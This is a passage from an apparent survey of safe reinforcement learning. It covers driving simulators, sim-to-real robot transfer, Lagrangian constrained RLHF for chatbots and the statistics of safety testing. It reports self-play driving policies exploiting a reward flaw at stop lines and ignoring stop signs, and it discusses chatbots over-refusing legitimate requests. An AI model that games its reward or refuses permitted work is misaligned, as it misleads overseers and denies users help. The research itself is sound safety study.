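One objection to the case for variety is that a simulator varies only what its designers thought to vary. Every GIGAFLOW vehicle follows the same basic equations of motion, and *TerraZero* (2026) criticizes GIGAFLOW's reliance on synthetic maps and homogeneous vehicle dynamics. Driving another billion simulated kilometers would not expose an error in those equations, which matters once the physics changes or the policy controls a real car. GIGAFLOW also leaves out most of perception, because its agents receive the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly and don't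 have to find them in a camera image.

Traffic in both the nuPlan and Waymax benchmarks follows versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps each car a safe distance behind the one ahead. Real drivers make mistakes that these simulated drivers don't. Scoring rules can also hide danger. For example, nuPlan does not penalize a policy for running a red light.

Self-play also assumes that other drivers behave like the agent. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained this way may be unable to coordinate safely with people. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) found signs of this in policies based on GIGAFLOW's ideas but trained on a single map of Tartu, Estonia. These policies relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate, ignored stop signs and exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic-light stop lines. They also did worse than GIGAFLOW on CARLA and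 Waymax. The single map may be part of the reason, but the project also differed from GIGAFLOW in scale and reward design.

GIGAFLOW's results count against the strongest version of this objection. Its policy trained only on synthetic roads and still did well in scenes from real recordings, whereas adding synthetic roads in MetaDrive did not help. GIGAFLOW's far longer training and more varied traffic may explain the difference, though no experiment has separated their effects.

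Rare events are harder to deal with. Suppose a child runs into the road in one scene out of 10,000. A random set of 10 training scenes will almost certainly not include this, while a set of 50,000 will include it about five times. But *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that self-play training samples every scene equally often by default, so the event makes up only about 0.01% of the scenes the agent trains on, however large the set.

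Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduce this problem by discarding training samples in which the action turned out about as well as the value network predicted, which can be up to 80% of the total. This shifts training from uneventful driving towards surprising moments. Cornelisse and colleagues propose showing the agent difficult scenes more often and adding a final stage of training among drivers who do not respond to the agent. Both approaches make better use of rare events, but only those that the simulator can already produce.

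PlusAI, a self-driving truck company that uses self-play, combines varied training with a separate safety layer. The company says that its learned planner proposes several paths and the safety layer checks them for collisions before the truck commits to one (PlusAI, 2026). The blocker in the gridworld had a similar role, but it checked only the next step. Checking a whole path can also catch a mistake whose consequences come a few seconds later, if the system correctly predicts where the other vehicles will be.

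## Changed dynamics, changed layouts and physical robots

The driving tests mostly put a trained policy on new roads and in new traffic. A policy can also have to control a heavier body than the simulated one, move on a more slippery floor, or run on a physical robot that no simulator copies exactly. Knight and Achiam (2020), in *Safely Transferring to Unsafe Environments with Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, described the aim as learning a safe, general policy in a low-stakes environment and then moving it to a more complex, high-stakes one without breaking the constraints. This differs from the safety transfer in CRAX, which adds a cost limit partway through training.

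### Agents that use their whole cost budget

Constrained training lets an agent incur cost up to a limit, and extra cost often brings more reward, so a well-trained agent often ends up at the limit. In an invented example, the Point robot earns a return of 30 at a cost of 25, which is the limit. On a more slippery floor, it spends 20% longer sliding through each hazard it clips and earns 2% less reward. Its return drops only to 29.4, but its cost rises to 30 and exceeds the limit. With the same 20% increase, a robot trained to a cost of 20 would have reached 24 and stayed within the limit.

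Reward can even improve while safety fails. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses once between two actions. Each action can lead to a place that yields one unit of reward and one unit of cost at every step, or to a place that yields neither. Suppose that in the simulator the first action leads to the costly place 55% of the time and the second 50%, and that the limit allows exactly 55%. The agent picks the first action. If the real probabilities are 60% and 55%, its cost is 9% over the limit, but its reward is also 9% higher than in the simulator. Because the agent has no margin, it exceeds the limit however slightly the simulator underestimates the probability.

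Small errors can also add up over an episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, bound the difference between a policy's simulated and real cost:

gap ≤ c_max / (1 − γ) × (ε₀ + γε_T / (1 − γ))

Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, γ is the discount factor, and ε₀ and ε_T measure how far the simulator's starting states and transition probabilities differ from the real ones. With c_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and identical starting states, an ε_T of 0.001 allows a gap of about 10, when the total discounted cost is at most 100. This is a worst case, and most errors produce a smaller gap.

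### A guide trained with disturbed actions

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) trained two agents, a guide and a student. The guide trains in a simulator or laboratory, where violations do no harm. It receives costs but no task reward, only a bonus for moving around, so that it does not learn to stand still. The student then learns the real task, relying on the guide and imitating it until it can act safely on its own. They proved that a guide that is safe in training is also safe on the real task, but they assumed that the dynamics relevant to safety are the same in the guide's training environment and the real task.

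Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dropped this assumption. They disturbed the guide's actions during training, because a change in mass or friction acts much like an extra disturbance. At each step, the robot carried out this mixture:

action = (1 − α) × guide's action + α × disturbance

The disturbance was either random noise or an action from an opponent trained to maximize cost. A third version instead rewarded the guide for acting more randomly. Zubia and colleagues proved that a guide stays safe after the transfer if it is safe under a wide enough range of dynamics in training. No general formula links α to that range, so they tried several values of α.

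They tested the guides with the Point robot on three tasks, multiplying its mass and friction by eight values each, from 0.5 to 1.5. The table gives the expected cost of the guides trained with random noise, first for the worst of the 64 combinations and then averaged over all of them:

| Noise strength α | One hazard (limit 5) | Five hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight movable vases (limit 25) |
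|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805; 317 | 863; 269 | 537; 89 |
| 0.06 | 843; 222 | 353; 41 | 635; 131 |
| 0.12 | 874; 438 | 843; 179 | 90; 34 |
| 0.17 | 781; 151 | 693; 110 | 725; 96 |
| 0.23 | 2; 0.2 | 91; 22 | 286; 127 |
| 0.29 | 3; 0.1 | 96; 18 | 859; 168 |
| 0.35 | 135; 12 | 272; 59 | 834; 190 |

The right amount of noise greatly reduced cost on every task, and the guides moved around roughly as much as before. But only two guides in the table stayed within the limit under all 64 combinations, both on the task with one hazard. None of the 18 guides trained against an opponent did. On the two harder tasks, even the lowest average cost was above the limit.

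The best α also seems to depend on the task. A strength of 0.29 worked well with one hazard or five, but on the hardest task it did worse than no noise at all. Zubia and colleagues caution against comparing values of α this way because each result comes from a single batch of guides. Their data support the warning. Two guides trained at a strength of zero, one from the noise experiments and one from the randomness-reward experiments, had worst-case costs of 805 and 147 on the one-hazard task. Other differences in training may explain part of that gap. Training several guides at each strength would show whether α needs tuning for each task.

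### Safe guides and unsafe students

A guide that is safe on its own may still fail to protect a student. In this method, the student controls the robot until it incurs a cost, and then the guide takes over. Zubia and colleagues compared the cost of a guided student's first round of training with that of a student learning from scratch. On the one-hazard task, the guide trained at α = 0.29 had a worst-case cost of only 3 when it acted alone. When it assisted a student that chose its actions partly at random, the average cost over the 64 combinations was 19% lower than with no guide, but the worst-case cost was almost three times as high. A likely reason is that the guide takes over only after the student has driven into a hazard, and a guide that rarely enters hazards gets little practice at leaving them.

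The best result came from a full training run on the five-hazard task, with the robot's mass raised by half and its friction cut by half. Zubia and colleagues chose this combination because it looked hardest for the guides. A student with a robust guide was almost completely safe from the start, and at first earned more reward than a student with an ordinary guide.

Other combinations were harder for students with this guide. In the worst of the 64 combinations, a partly random student's first-round cost was 86% higher than when learning from scratch. For a student whose policy always picks the same action in the same state, the cost was 56% lower than when learning from scratch, still well short of a fully safe transfer.

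### Learning a new layout from past episodes

A guide has to be prepared for changes in the simulator, before deployment. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead trained agents to adapt after deployment without changing the numbers inside their networks. The method, SCARED, uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The agent's input includes the states, actions, rewards and costs from its earlier episodes in the same environment. If the agent hits an obstacle in its third episode, the collision is part of its input in the fourth, and it can avoid that spot. It learns to use its history this way by training on many different layouts.

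The user sets a cost budget, which the network also receives as an input. The number starts at the full budget and falls with every unit of cost, so after three collisions, an agent with a budget of 10 receives a 7. During training, the budget varied at random, and the objective penalized only the episodes that exceeded it:

objective = total return − λ × total cost above the budget

A single λ covers all episodes and rises while the worst episode is over budget. Using a separate λ for each episode made training less stable. Moeini and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, if these updates settle on a policy and λ, that pair solves the original constrained problem. They did not prove that the updates will settle.

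In one test, the agent started at the center of a 9×9 grid with obstacles on 25 cells and could sense only its own position. Obstacles and goals tended to be near the center in training and near the edge in testing, so that the agent could not succeed by interpolating between familiar layouts. Similar tests used the Point and Car robots without hazard sensors. The test layouts make the agent's first steps safer because there are fewer obstacles around the start, but the agent has to travel farther to the goal and pass more obstacles near the edge.

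Moeini and colleagues compared SCARED with three baselines:

| Method | How it adapts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCARED | Uses its history | Return rose and cost fell on all tasks |
| Safe algorithm distillation | Uses its history, after learning to imitate records of PPO-Lagrangian's training | Slower progress on the grid; cost did not fall on the Point and Car tasks |
| SafeMeta | Updates its network | Higher returns on separate speed-limit tasks, but no fewer violations |
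| MAML with a cost penalty | Updates its network | Did not combine safety with high return on any task |

SCARED also earned higher returns when given a larger budget, and nearly all its episodes stayed within that budget, while the baselines showed no consistent response to budget changes. On the grid, SCARED used about 1 million steps of experience and 6 million parameters, compared with 4 million steps and 25 million parameters for the distillation baseline, so its advantage did not come from more data or a larger network.

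The test was narrower than a move to a real robot, because the physics stayed the same and the test budgets were within the training range. SCARED also performed poorly with a history of 150 steps instead of 1,500. The agent cannot see obstacles, so it has to find them by hitting them, which may be acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car.

### From simulation to a race car and a walking robot

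Researchers commonly prepare a policy for hardware with domain randomization, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, with masses, friction or motor strengths drawn from a range meant to include the real values. In constrained training, the limit applies to the average cost over these versions. The agent may therefore be unsafe in some versions, and the real robot may resemble one of those or differ from every version used in training.

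SPiDR adds a pessimistic estimate of cost. At every training step, it computes the next state under several sets of physical parameters and measures how much the predictions differ. It then trains on a higher cost:

c̃ = c + w·v

Here c is the ordinary cost, v is the variance of the predictions summed over the components of the state, and w sets how cautious the agent is. (The paper calls this weight λ, but it is not the Lagrange multiplier.) If w·v averages 0.01 over an episode of 1,000 steps, it adds 10 to the cost, so an agent with a limit of 25 can incur only 15 units of ordinary cost. The added cost is largest where the simulator's predictions are least certain. On a task where a cart swings a pole upright, for example, the predictions differed most when the pole was near vertical, because a small push can then determine which way it falls.

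As and colleagues tested the method on two physical robots, with policies trained only in simulation, like some of the policies for Honari and colleagues' coffee-pouring arm:

| Robot | What incurs cost | Trials per policy | Domain randomization | SPiDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled race car | Hitting obstacles (more for harder impacts) or leaving the arena | 5 | Far over the limit | Within the limit |
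| Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot | Moving any joint beyond 75% of its maximum angle | 10 | Far over the limit | Within the limit |

Domain randomization had met both limits in simulation. The result on the Go1 was the same with PPO and SAC. These results are average costs, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit even with SPiDR.

SPiDR's caution did not lower reward much on either robot. On the race car, SPiDR earned more reward than domain randomization, whose faster policies often overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. With a third method, RAMU, the Go1 followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but this comparison was uneven because RAMU used its default settings and trained in a single version of the simulator.

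### Choosing the range and the degree of caution

In domain randomization, a designer must choose which physical parameters to vary and by how much. A wider range is not always enough. In a simulated version of the race-car task, As and colleagues widened the throttle range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policy still broke the limit in testing. Unlike the test simulator, the training simulator left out the forces between tires and ground, and varying the throttle probably could not make up for this. SPiDR met the limit on this task.

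Another option is to train with a lower cost limit, which Spoor and colleagues suggested investigating. As and colleagues tried limits of 7.5 and 0 for the race car. Both reduced the cost on the physical car but did not bring it within the original limit. At 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the limit. A lower limit also makes the agent equally cautious everywhere, including where the simulator is accurate.

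SPiDR's degree of caution, w, has to suit the task. A value of 45 was enough on the physical race car, while 0.6 was enough on a simulated task of balancing a pole, at some cost in reward. Part of this difference probably comes from units, because v adds up variances of positions, speeds and angles. As and colleagues recommend choosing w in three steps:

1. Measure the typical size of v in simulation.
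2. Choose a range of w that makes w·v about as large as the ordinary cost.
3. Start with the largest w on the real robot and reduce it until the cost is close to the limit.

Starting with a high w should make the first run safe if the designer has judged the simulator's accuracy correctly. But the third step tunes the method on the same robot used for the final result. It also removes most of the safety margin, so worn motors or a new floor could push the robot over the limit again.

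Tangri and Calliess tested SPiDR on three simulated tasks, with 20 seeds each. They trained policies in a deliberately optimistic simulator and deployed them in a second simulator that stood in for the real world. SPiDR stayed safe on all three tasks, but Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty separately for each target environment.

### Checking a policy before deployment

Tangri and Calliess propose a different approach, Dejavu, for a robot that already has a safe policy. They train a new policy in simulation and estimate its real cost from recordings of the old one. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, the costs that follow count twice as much in the estimate. The robot switches only if a statistical upper bound on the new policy's cost is within the limit. In their experiments, they capped the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy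 at 10%, however many updates the robot received.

On the same three tasks, Dejavu stayed safe and earned more reward than SPiDR. CPO, trained directly in the target environment, earned the most reward but often exceeded the limit. An older testing method, HCPI, was safe but barely improved on the original policy.

Dejavu's guarantee still holds when the simulator is inaccurate, but more recordings may be needed. The number also depends on the new policy's safety margin. When noise in the recordings is the main difficulty, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed. A policy exactly at its limit has no margin, so more data will not reliably get it through the test.

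The method needed up to 10 million steps in the target environment on two of the tasks, which would take a physical robot a long time. It works best when the new policy resembles the old one. If their action probabilities differ too much, the method caps the weights, which can make the estimated cost too low. The guarantee assumes that the robot's dynamics stay fixed, so it does not cover a robot whose motors wear out after the test.

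## Constrained training of language and robot foundation models

The policies in most of these experiments are small networks trained from scratch for one kind of task. Researchers also apply the Lagrangian method to foundation models, which are large networks trained first on broad collections of text, images or recorded behavior and then further for a particular use. For a chatbot, the language model is the policy, and an episode is one answer to a user's prompt.

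### A limit on harmful answers

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate network called the reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. A refusal to explain how to commit a crime could rank high for harmlessness and low for helpfulness.

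The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C, which aims to give unsafe answers a positive score and safe answers a negative one. For a prompt x and an answer y, the training problem is:

maximize E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a rule on each possible answer, so they limited the average cost instead. They adjusted λ during training, using a moving average of the cost.

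They compared this adaptive λ with seven fixed penalty weights, using GPT-4 to judge the answers against those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but gave smaller improvements than the adaptive λ. They tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have found a better fixed weight.

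### New settings in every round

The full experiment had three rounds, each with new answers, new human labels and new reward and cost models. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful before this training and 2.45% after the third round. According to the cost model, answers became clearly safer in the first round and safer again in the second, while the third mainly made them more helpful.

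The decline cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone. From the second round, researchers also looked for prompts that made the latest model misbehave (red-teaming) and added them to the training data. They held out a tenth of these prompts for evaluation, so part of the test closely resembled the training data.

The researchers also changed the safety settings by hand between rounds:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
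|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of λ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The results do not show how much harm would have remained with the settings from the first round.

### When the cost model is wrong

In Safety Gym, the simulator computes directly whether the robot is inside a hazard. For a chatbot, another network estimates the cost, and it can be wrong, especially for answers unlike those in its training data. In the first round, the cost model of Dai and colleagues classified 95.6% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was lower in the next two rounds, at 84.5% and 85.9%, perhaps because the red-team prompts were harder to judge.

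*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes this cost model for reacting to alarming keywords instead of an answer's meaning. It also argues that training on comparisons can give a safe answer a positive cost just because another safe answer was slightly safer. The safety labels should reduce this second problem, since they push the costs of safe answers below zero. The paper's own method trains the cost model only on safe and unsafe labels and replaces the adaptive λ with a fixed penalty.

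Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, shows how a wrong cost estimate misdirects the multiplier. The experiment trained a model with 2 billion parameters that answers questions about images. It set two limits: the model should help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of legitimate ones. An existing 4-billion-parameter model estimated both rates. If such a scorer overstates a rate by b, a multiplier that settles between zero and its maximum does so where

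true rate = limit − b

The scorer measured a refusal rate of 18% on legitimate requests where the labeled rate was 2%, so b was 0.16. Meeting the limit of 0.10 would have required a true refusal rate of −0.06, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, which worked against the limit on harm.

Han corrected the scorer's average with about 200 labeled answers per question. On adversarial prompts outside the training set, the model gave harmful help in 8.9% of cases when trained without limits, 7.6% with limits and the uncorrected scorer, and 4.8% with limits and the corrected scorer. These are averages over three seeds, and the corrected version did better than training without limits in every seed. Refusals of legitimate but risky-looking requests rose from 1.3% to 4.0%.

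The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), caused a separate problem. It compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their rewards to a standard spread. Suppose two answers to a harmful request have estimated harm of 0.2 and 0.4, and the reward is 1 − (1 + λ) × harm. At λ = 0 the rewards are 0.8 and 0.6, and at λ = 4 they are 0 and −1. After rescaling, both pairs become +1 and −1, so λ has no effect, and no choice of its learning rate could fix this. In Han's runs with this flaw, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while harm ended at 10.2%, no better than without limits.

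### Whatever users type

A robot benchmark draws its test layouts from a known generator, whereas a chatbot has to respond to whatever people type, including adversarial prompts written to get harmful answers. Its average cost depends on the mix of prompts it receives. If a model answers 20% of adversarial prompts harmfully and all other prompts safely, its overall harm rate is 2% when one prompt in ten is adversarial and 10% when half are.

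Han's results show that a limit on the harm rate can hold on one set of prompts and fail on another. The limit was 10%. The harm rate was 3.2% over the last 20 training steps of one corrected run, and the three-seed average on the main test prompts was 4.8%. On HADES, a benchmark whose attacks hide the harmful intent in specially optimized images, the harm rate was 12.8%, which was above the limit but less than half the 28.9% without limits.

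Very safe answers can also offset unsafe ones when a constraint applies to the average cost. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". If two answers have costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. This is worse than the averaging problem in Safety Gym, where costs are never negative, so a very safe episode cannot cancel out the cost of an unsafe one.

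The RePO method replaces every negative cost with zero, so safe answers can't offset unsafe ones. It was tested on a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the usual average limit brought no further safety improvement, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. That count comes from the training batches, so it is weak evidence of safety on new prompts. Because RePO's cost is never negative, the basic update with a limit of zero could raise λ but never lower it.

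*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to satisfy the cost limit with a chosen probability, which resembles the statistical check Tangri and Calliess proposed for robots. It measures harm with its own trained cost model, so the confidence level can account for the limited number of sampled answers, but not for mistakes in the cost model or for users who send different prompts.

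### Solving for the multiplier before training

RLHF usually includes a penalty, with weight β, that keeps the model close to its starting version. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, use this penalty to calculate λ in advance. For any λ, the best policy has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp((reward − λ × cost) / β)

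Suppose the starting model gives a safe and an unsafe answer equally often, the unsafe one earns 1 more unit of reward and has a cost of 1, and β is 0.1. For the unsafe answer to appear 10% of the time, it must be one ninth as likely as the safe one, so the formula gives λ = 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. Like the entropy bonus in the two-policy example, the penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with λ.

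Huang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, scored them, used a simple calculation on the stored scores to find λ, and then trained Alpaca-7B once with that λ. They did this for eight required levels of safety improvement, and the calculation predicted the measured improvements on test prompts well. This method removes λ's learning rate and starting value as sensitive settings, though β remains. The same cost model was used to predict and measure the improvements, so their agreement does not show that the cost model was right. Their proof bounds the shortfall in safety by the cost model's error, but they measure that error on the starting model's answers to prompts from the same dataset.

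*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reduces the problem to the same kind of one-variable calculation and applies the result while the model generates answers. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) still adjusts λ during training but changes the update rule so that the final model provably converges.

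The clearest measurement of sensitivity comes from *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which used constrained supervised learning, rather than reinforcement learning, to reorder search results. With the standard Lagrangian, the ranking score fell from 0.711 to 0.488 when the step size of λ was cut from 1.0 to 0.001. With an added penalty on the squared violation, the score stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. It is unknown whether the penalty would help chatbot training as much.

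### A household robot that follows instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added constrained training to SPOC, a model of this kind that had learned by imitating demonstrations in simulated homes. The robot had to find an object in one of several rooms, pick up an object in front of it, or do both in sequence.

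Each unsafe event cost 1. Examples include getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that had just left the camera's view, and touching a hot stove. The simulator detected these events, so the cost was not a learned estimate. The limit was 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, a method that trains the same kind of model for task success alone. The table gives success rate, then average cost:

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
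|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%; 12.4 | 75.0%; 4.8 | 86.5%; 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%; 7.1 | 91.8%; 7.5 | 92.8%; 0.4 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5%; 43.4 | 45.0%; 18.2 | 63.7%; 8.1 |

The paper's headline cost reduction of 83.58% equals the fall in the sum of the three costs. Zhang and colleagues also tried several fixed penalties, and the adaptive λ achieved a higher success rate than any fixed penalty that met the limit.

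The update rule still mattered on the task of finding an object. PID control gave a cost of 1.6, under the limit of about 2.3, but an augmented Lagrangian gave 3.3. On the combined task, all three update rules had costs close to 8.

### Changed scenes and reworded commands

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained robot with changed colors, lighting and materials, separately and all together. On the finding task, success fell only from 86.5% to between 80% and 84%, but cost rose from 1.9 to between 2.5 and 3.2, exceeding the limit of 2.3 in all four tests. The paper describes the safety benefits as largely preserved, which is true only relative to FLaRe, since the robot was still much safer than FLaRe was in unchanged scenes.

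Rewording the instructions also raised SafeVLA's cost, to 2.5 with synonyms and to 4.0 with a different sentence structure. Synonyms raised FLaRe's cost far more, from 12.4 to 41.5. In a separate dataset with 81 types of scene, including hospitals and shops, SafeVLA's average cost was 1.0 and FLaRe's was 10.5, at similar success rates. New kinds of rooms therefore did not always make the robot less safe.

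Varied training was again important. Training with the same method in simple one-room scenes raised cost on the finding task from 1.9 to 5.0 and reduced success to 64.5%.

They also deployed a policy for picking up objects on a physical two-armed robot. Videos show it avoiding obstacles, but the paper gives no success or collision rates, so it doesn't measure how safely the policy transferred. The physical robot also received estimated object positions instead of raw images, which made the task easier.

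Later work moves away from the multiplier. *ShieldVLA* (2026) estimates which states are still safe, maximizes reward in those states, and switches to recovery near danger. It reports an average cost 57% lower than SafeVLA's over five benchmarks, and a success rate 0.13 higher. Its safety scores come from a vision-language model, and *SafeDojo* (2026) predicts collisions with a learned video model, so both bring learned costs into robotics. *VLSA* (2025) argues that training alone leaves safety dependent on the model's probabilistic outputs, so it adds a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot runs.

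### From small models to large ones

There is almost no direct evidence on whether safety settings chosen on a small model work on a larger one. The language models trained by Dai, Huang, Peng, Han and their colleagues have between 2 and 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reused the 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models from Safe RLHF in an experiment on a single graphics card, but this tested only whether those models can be reused, not the safety settings.

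SafeVLA allows an indirect comparison with Spoor and colleagues' results because it uses the same multiplier learning rate, 0.035, that they used for the Point robot and other simulated bodies. On the finding task, cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps and stayed there. However, SafeVLA started the multiplier λ at 0.001, where Spoor and colleagues used 1.0, and set the policy's learning rate to 0.00002 instead of 0.0003. The paper reports no sweep of the multiplier's learning rate, so many other values may have worked too.

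## Evidence that a method works outside its training scenario

A safe method can score well for reasons that say little about how it would perform elsewhere. Its designers may have tuned it on the test task, searched longer for its settings than for its rivals' settings, or tested it in environments much like the training ones. The average may also hide a few disastrous episodes. Each of these explanations calls for its own test:

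| Test | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fix all settings before seeing the test environments | The settings suit only the test tasks |
| Report the tuning budget and give every method the same one | The winner had a longer search |
| Test in environments that differ in kind from the training ones | The agent learned only the training layouts, hazards or physics |
| Count violations per episode and show the worst episodes beside the mean | A good average hides dangerous episodes |
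| Count failures at the task as well | The agent is safe because it does nothing |
| Repeat the test at several cost limits | The method works only at one limit |

To test method transfer, a researcher freezes the settings and trains a new policy on each test task. To test policy transfer, the researcher freezes the trained network as well.

### Frozen settings and equal budgets

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues describe a well-known example of freezing hyperparameters. For a suite of 57 Atari games, researchers proposed tuning on five and keeping the same settings for the rest. Patterson and colleagues add that researchers still know little about how to choose the tuning tasks.

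An equal budget means trying the same number of settings for every method, however many hyperparameters each has. If one method has one hyperparameter and another has two, a researcher could try six values for the first and six pairs of values for the second. Default settings are no substitute for a search. On the Lunar Lander task, a freely available version of the DQN algorithm looked much worse than a similar new method until Patterson and colleagues retuned it.

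Testing a Safety Gym agent on new layouts from the training generator is a weak test of whether a method works outside its training scenario, because the agent already faces a new layout in every episode. A stronger test changes the type of hazard, the physics, the sensors or the behavior of other road users. In MetaDrive, for example, training on more generated roads did not improve driving in recorded traffic.

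### Counting failed episodes

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose an acceptance test for a buyer who can run a trained agent but cannot look inside it. An episode fails if the agent does not complete the task or if its cost exceeds a set budget. They ran each agent for 10,000 episodes and accepted it only if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. These are the results for the Point robot's goal task, with a budget of 100 per episode:

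| Agent | Missed the goal | Exceeded the budget | Either failure | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% |

Only TRPO-Lagrangian passes the combined test of task success and safety. PPO would pass a test of task success alone, and PPO-Lagrangian would pass a test of safety alone. Each row describes a single trained policy, so the table cannot show how often TRPO-Lagrangian would produce an acceptable policy.

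The budget of 100 is also generous, because GS and colleagues trained the Lagrangian agents with a limit of 25 on average cost. They repeated the calculation for TRPO-Lagrangian with other budgets. Averaged over nine levels of small disturbance, the bound was 3.3% at a budget of 100 and 47.5% at 25. An agent whose average cost is close to 25 will exceed 25 in many episodes, so a designer has to choose the per-episode budget separately from the limit on average cost.

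Tightening the constraint may not control the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stronger kinds of constraint on the navigation task PointGoal1, including some that responded directly to the highest-cost episodes. As the penalties grew, return fell toward zero, but the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two velocity tasks, several methods brought that average within the limit of 25 and kept a useful return. One of them was an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit. Controlling the worst episodes on a velocity task is therefore poor evidence that a method will control them in navigation.

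*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of recent episode costs during training with a safe reference distribution, and switches from pursuing reward to recovery when the highest-cost episodes no longer match it. This made violations during training rarer and less severe, but a trained agent still needs a separate test.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes n independent test episodes without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

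p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50. It takes about 30,000 clean episodes to show that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 10,000. At 1,000 steps per episode, that is 30 million steps, nearly as many as Spoor and colleagues used to train each of their agents.

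Each failure increases the number of test episodes needed. GS and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 306 with ten and 2,275 with 100. An agent whose true failure rate is just below the threshold needs the most testing, because a slightly worse agent would produce nearly the same results.

### Thirty thousand episodes on twenty layouts

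The rule of three requires independent episodes. Suppose a researcher runs 30,000 episodes without a violation, but on only 20 randomly chosen layouts, 1,500 on each. Repeated runs on one layout provide almost no evidence about other layouts, so the sample size for a claim about new layouts is 20. Up to 13.9% of layouts could still be unsafe, whereas treating all the episodes as independent would give a bound of 0.01%. Running one episode on each of 30,000 layouts would take the same number of steps and support a much stronger claim.

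*Physical AI* warns that robot trials can also depend on each other when they share a setup or operator, or run continuously. *LEAF* (2026), which tests whether AI-controlled robots notice and correct their own failures, uses three versions of each of 40 tasks. It compares two AI models using the task as the unit of analysis, since results on the three versions of a task tend to agree. However, its confidence intervals for individual models count all 120 versions separately, so they may be too narrow.

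The same reasoning limits claims about methods. PPOLag met the CRAX cost limit on all eight tasks at Level 3. Even if those tasks were a random sample of all the tasks of interest, eight successes would leave an upper bound of 31% on the share of tasks where the method fails. Benchmark designers choose tasks deliberately, so even that figure is optimistic.

### How tuning produces a clean record

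Suppose a researcher tries ten settings, each of which produces an agent that violates the limit in 5% of episodes. The researcher tests each agent in 20 episodes and keeps the one with the fewest violations. A single agent has a 0.95²⁰ = 36% chance of a clean record. The chance that at least one of the ten has a clean record is

1 − (1 − 0.36)¹⁰ ≈ 99%

The researcher will almost certainly be able to report zero violations, although all ten agents are equally unsafe.

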